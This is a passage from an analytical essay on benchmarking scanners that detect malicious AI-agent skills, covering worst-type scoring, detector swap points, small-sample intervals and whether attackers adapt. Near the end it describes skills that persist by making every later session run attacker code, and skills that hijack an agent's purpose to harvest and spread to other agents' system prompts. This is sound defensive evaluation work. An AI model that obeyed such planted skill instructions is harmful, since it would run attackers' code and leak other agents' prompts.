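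**The worst-type rule** has a precedent in biometrics. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) is an international standard for testing whether devices such as fingerprint readers can recognise fakes. Fakes made from the same materials by the same method form a "species", and testers calculate a separate error rate for each species. The standard also defines an error rate for the most successful species within a given attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

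ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species of fake and 100 attempts with each. System 1 detects every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. System 2 detects 85% of each species. System 1 has the higher average but is less secure, since an attacker who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time. If something else prevents attackers from using that species, System 1 is better. System 1 has the higher average recall as long as the tenth species makes up less than 15% of attacks, so a fairly small increase from the 10% in the test would reverse the order.

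The standard's introduction also explains why a representative set of fakes may be impossible to find. Thickness, moisture, age and the mixture of materials can affect the result, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint. Results on those species wouldn't apply to the next set of materials.

The worst-type rule doesn't solve this problem because it covers only the types in the test. Adding another type can lower the score but never raise it, so a tester who includes few types will tend to report a better worst case than one who includes many. The limit on attack potential is also important, because without it an attack that hardly anyone could carry out might determine the score.

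### Swap points and leads that no mix can reverse

Like the invented detectors A and B, VirusTotal and AI-Infra-Guard change places as the mix of attacks changes. AI-Infra-Guard leads by 0.515 on credential theft, and VirusTotal leads by 0.264 on malware delivery. If w is the share of malware delivery and the rest is credential theft, the scores are equal at

w = 0.515 / (0.515 + 0.264) ≈ 0.66

VirusTotal therefore scores higher when malware delivery makes up more than about 66% of these attacks. Malware delivery accounts for 95% of the wild skills with one of these two behaviours and 44% of the generated ones.

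The same calculation for all six pairs of scanners gives:

| Pair | Which scanner leads on these two behaviours |
|---|---|
| VirusTotal and AI-Infra-Guard | VirusTotal above 66% malware delivery, otherwise AI-Infra-Guard |
| Cisco and Sentry | Cisco above 75%, otherwise Sentry |
| VirusTotal and Sentry | VirusTotal above 97%, otherwise Sentry |
| Cisco and VirusTotal | Cisco on every mix |
| Cisco and AI-Infra-Guard | Cisco on every mix |
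| Sentry and AI-Infra-Guard | Sentry on every mix |

Cisco's scanner leads VirusTotal on both behaviours, so no mix can reverse their order. The same holds for any number of types. If detector A has recall aₖ on type k and detector B has recall bₖ, the difference between their overall scores is

R(A) − R(B) = Σ wₖ (aₖ − bₖ)

If A is at least as good as B on every type, none of the terms is negative, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree on the ranking. The last three pairs in the table meet this condition on all four behaviours, not just these two.

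Such a lead may disappear when another attack type is added. On the full benchmark, AI-Infra-Guard did slightly better than Cisco's scanner on skills that insert false content into the agent's output, so it would rank first in a mix with enough of those attacks. Differences within a type can also change the ranking. For example, VirusTotal's 99.3% on malware delivery does not hold for the generated skills.

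The rule also doesn't account for false alarms. Cisco's scanner flagged more than twice as many harmless skills as AI-Infra-Guard did. A company that can't investigate so many alerts might reasonably choose AI-Infra-Guard, even if Cisco's scanner is better at detecting all the attacks the company expects.

Readers can make these comparisons only if testers publish the number of attacks and detections for each type. Guo and colleagues report percentages and cell sizes for four scanners and four behaviours, so readers can calculate the counts. They don't give the same breakdown of the in-the-wild results for the other eight configurations.

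### Small cells

Recall on 15 or 18 skills is a very rough estimate. Here are 95% intervals for some of the wild results, on the assumption that the skills are independent:

| Scanner and behaviour | Detected | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, privilege escalation | 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 0.2% to 32% |
| The other three scanners, privilege escalation | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
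| AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco, data theft | 14 of 18 | 77.8% | 52% to 94% |
| Sentry, data theft | 15 of 18 | 83.3% | 59% to 96% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, credential theft | 20 of 33 | 60.6% | 42% to 77% |
| Cisco, credential theft | 24 of 33 | 72.7% | 55% to 87% |
| Sentry, credential theft | 27 of 33 | 81.8% | 64% to 93% |

VirusTotal is clearly weak outside malware delivery, even though the samples are small. Sentry's lead over Cisco is unclear because the two scanners differ by only three skills on credential theft, the behaviour they detect worst, and by one on data theft.

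Equal weights make this uncertainty worse, because they give a cell of 15 skills as much influence as a cell of 609. One missed privilege-escalation skill lowers the score by 1.7 percentage points, while one missed malware-delivery skill lowers it by 0.04. If nₖ is the number of attacks in cell k and wₖ is its weight, the standard error of the overall score is approximately

√( Σ wₖ² rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ )

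For AI-Infra-Guard, this gives a 95% margin of about 6 points with equal weights and 3 points with the observed mix. Even the 6-point margin is too small, because the scanner detects all 15 privilege escalation attacks and the formula therefore assigns no uncertainty to its recall on that type.

The swap points are uncertain too. For VirusTotal and AI-Infra-Guard, the 95% interval is very roughly 55% to 75%, and it is this wide mostly because only 33 skills steal credentials. The wild set's 95% share is well above that range and the generated set's 44% is below it, so the uncertainty doesn't affect which scanner leads at either share, but it would matter to a company that expects a share of about 65%.

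The worst-type score is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of many noisy results. In MalSkillBench, 27 of the prompt-injection cells contain an average of 13 generated skills. Suppose each of these cells has exactly 13 skills and a detector's true recall is 90% in all of them. The detector has a 3.4% chance of catching nine or fewer skills in a given cell, and a 61% chance of doing so in at least one of the 27. Its measured worst-cell recall would then be 69% or less. Testers can reduce this error by setting a minimum cell size and repeating the test on new samples from the apparent worst cell.

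### Resampling by campaign

The intervals above are still too narrow if many skills come from the same attacker. A tester can allow for this with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,000 such draws for their intervals on detectors of hijacked agents. To account for campaigns, the tester draws whole campaigns instead of single attacks:

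1. Group the attacks by campaign or, if that is unknown, by the account that published them.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the original set, allowing the same group to come up more than once.
3. Put all the attacks from the chosen groups together and calculate recall.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

MalSkillBench's wild set has 50 accounts, two of which published 569 of the 703 skills. If a tester draws 50 accounts with replacement, the chance of drawing neither of the two large accounts is (48/50)⁵⁰, or 13%. Recall then depends entirely on the accounts that published the other 134 skills. VirusTotal missed 85 wild skills. If all 85 are among those 134, its recall on them is 37%, compared with 87.9% on the whole wild set. If most of the misses come from the two large accounts, its recall on the 134 is much higher.

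Guo and colleagues don't report recall by account, so readers can't settle this from the paper alone. The dataset is public, and anyone who can match its skills to accounts could calculate recall for each one. Because two accounts are so dominant, even a bootstrap by account would give only a rough interval. Reporting recall with each of the large accounts left out in turn would be simpler and perhaps more informative.

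### Do rare attack types matter?

Giving each behaviour equal weight would base 40% of the score on attacks that target the agent's goals, identity or instructions, though only 1.7% of the wild skills do this. A company might object that it needs protection from the attacks it actually receives. Frankl and colleagues make a similar point about software, where fixing many failures that almost never occur in use wastes testers' time and hardly improves the program.

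The usual reply is that attackers will switch to whatever the detector misses. ISO/IEC assumes this when it calls System 1 less secure. The incentive to switch can be large. VirusTotal missed 0.7% of the in-the-wild skills that deliver malware and 91% of those that steal credentials. If an attacker faced only this scanner and found both kinds of skill equally easy to write, they would prefer malware delivery only if each success were worth more than about 140 times as much as a successful credential theft.

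Not every attacker has to switch for the ranking to change. Suppose a share λ of attackers know which scanner they face and use only the behaviour it detects worst, while the others keep to the observed mix. On the four behaviours, the scores are

VirusTotal: 90.7% × (1 − λ) + 6.7% × λ

AI-Infra-Guard: 73.0% × (1 − λ) + 60.6% × λ

VirusTotal's lead disappears when λ reaches about 25%. This assumes that attackers have no trouble writing the new kind of attack, which may be true for credential theft but less so for attacks that need more skill.

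Attackers have an incentive to switch in this way, but whether they do is much less certain. Malware delivery dominates the wild set, which could suggest that attackers keep using a familiar method regardless of detectors. But VirusTotal's engines flagged nothing in at least one of these skills when researchers first described it, so its author had little reason to change. The wild set provides little evidence of what attackers do once a scanner blocks their usual method.

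The rare types may also be more common than they appear, because Guo and colleagues started from public reports. This kind of sampling bias is a familiar problem in security research. Arp and colleagues include it in their catalogue of pitfalls, which Abbasi and colleagues cite.

Some of the rare attacks in the wild set could do lasting damage. One skill, project-init, adds a command to the agent's settings so that every later session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never opens the skill again. Two others rewrite the agent's purpose and instruct it to collect other agents' system prompts and spread the same message to them. Guo and colleagues think such attacks show where the threat is heading. They may be right, but a handful of examples from a single collection isn't enough to establish a trend.

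The attack mix can change a great deal, as the earlier move from viruses to trojans shows. Gaps in detection may not have been the reason for that move, since trojans may have been more profitable. Trials in which researchers deliberately evade a detector, such as the one in *TraceGuard*, show that a determined attacker can find weaknesses, but they don't measure how many real attackers try.

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found only one, of a detector called Praetor, that tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Their own experiments also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt.

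ClawHub could provide better evidence, because it blocks skills that VirusTotal marks as malicious. If attackers respond to detectors, malware delivery should have become a smaller share of new malicious uploads after the blocking began, and behaviours that VirusTotal misses should have become a larger share. To test this, researchers would need dated samples from before and after the change, and a way of finding malicious skills that doesn't depend on VirusTotal. They would also need to compare ClawHub with a registry that didn't introduce the scanner, since the mix of attacks might have changed anyway.
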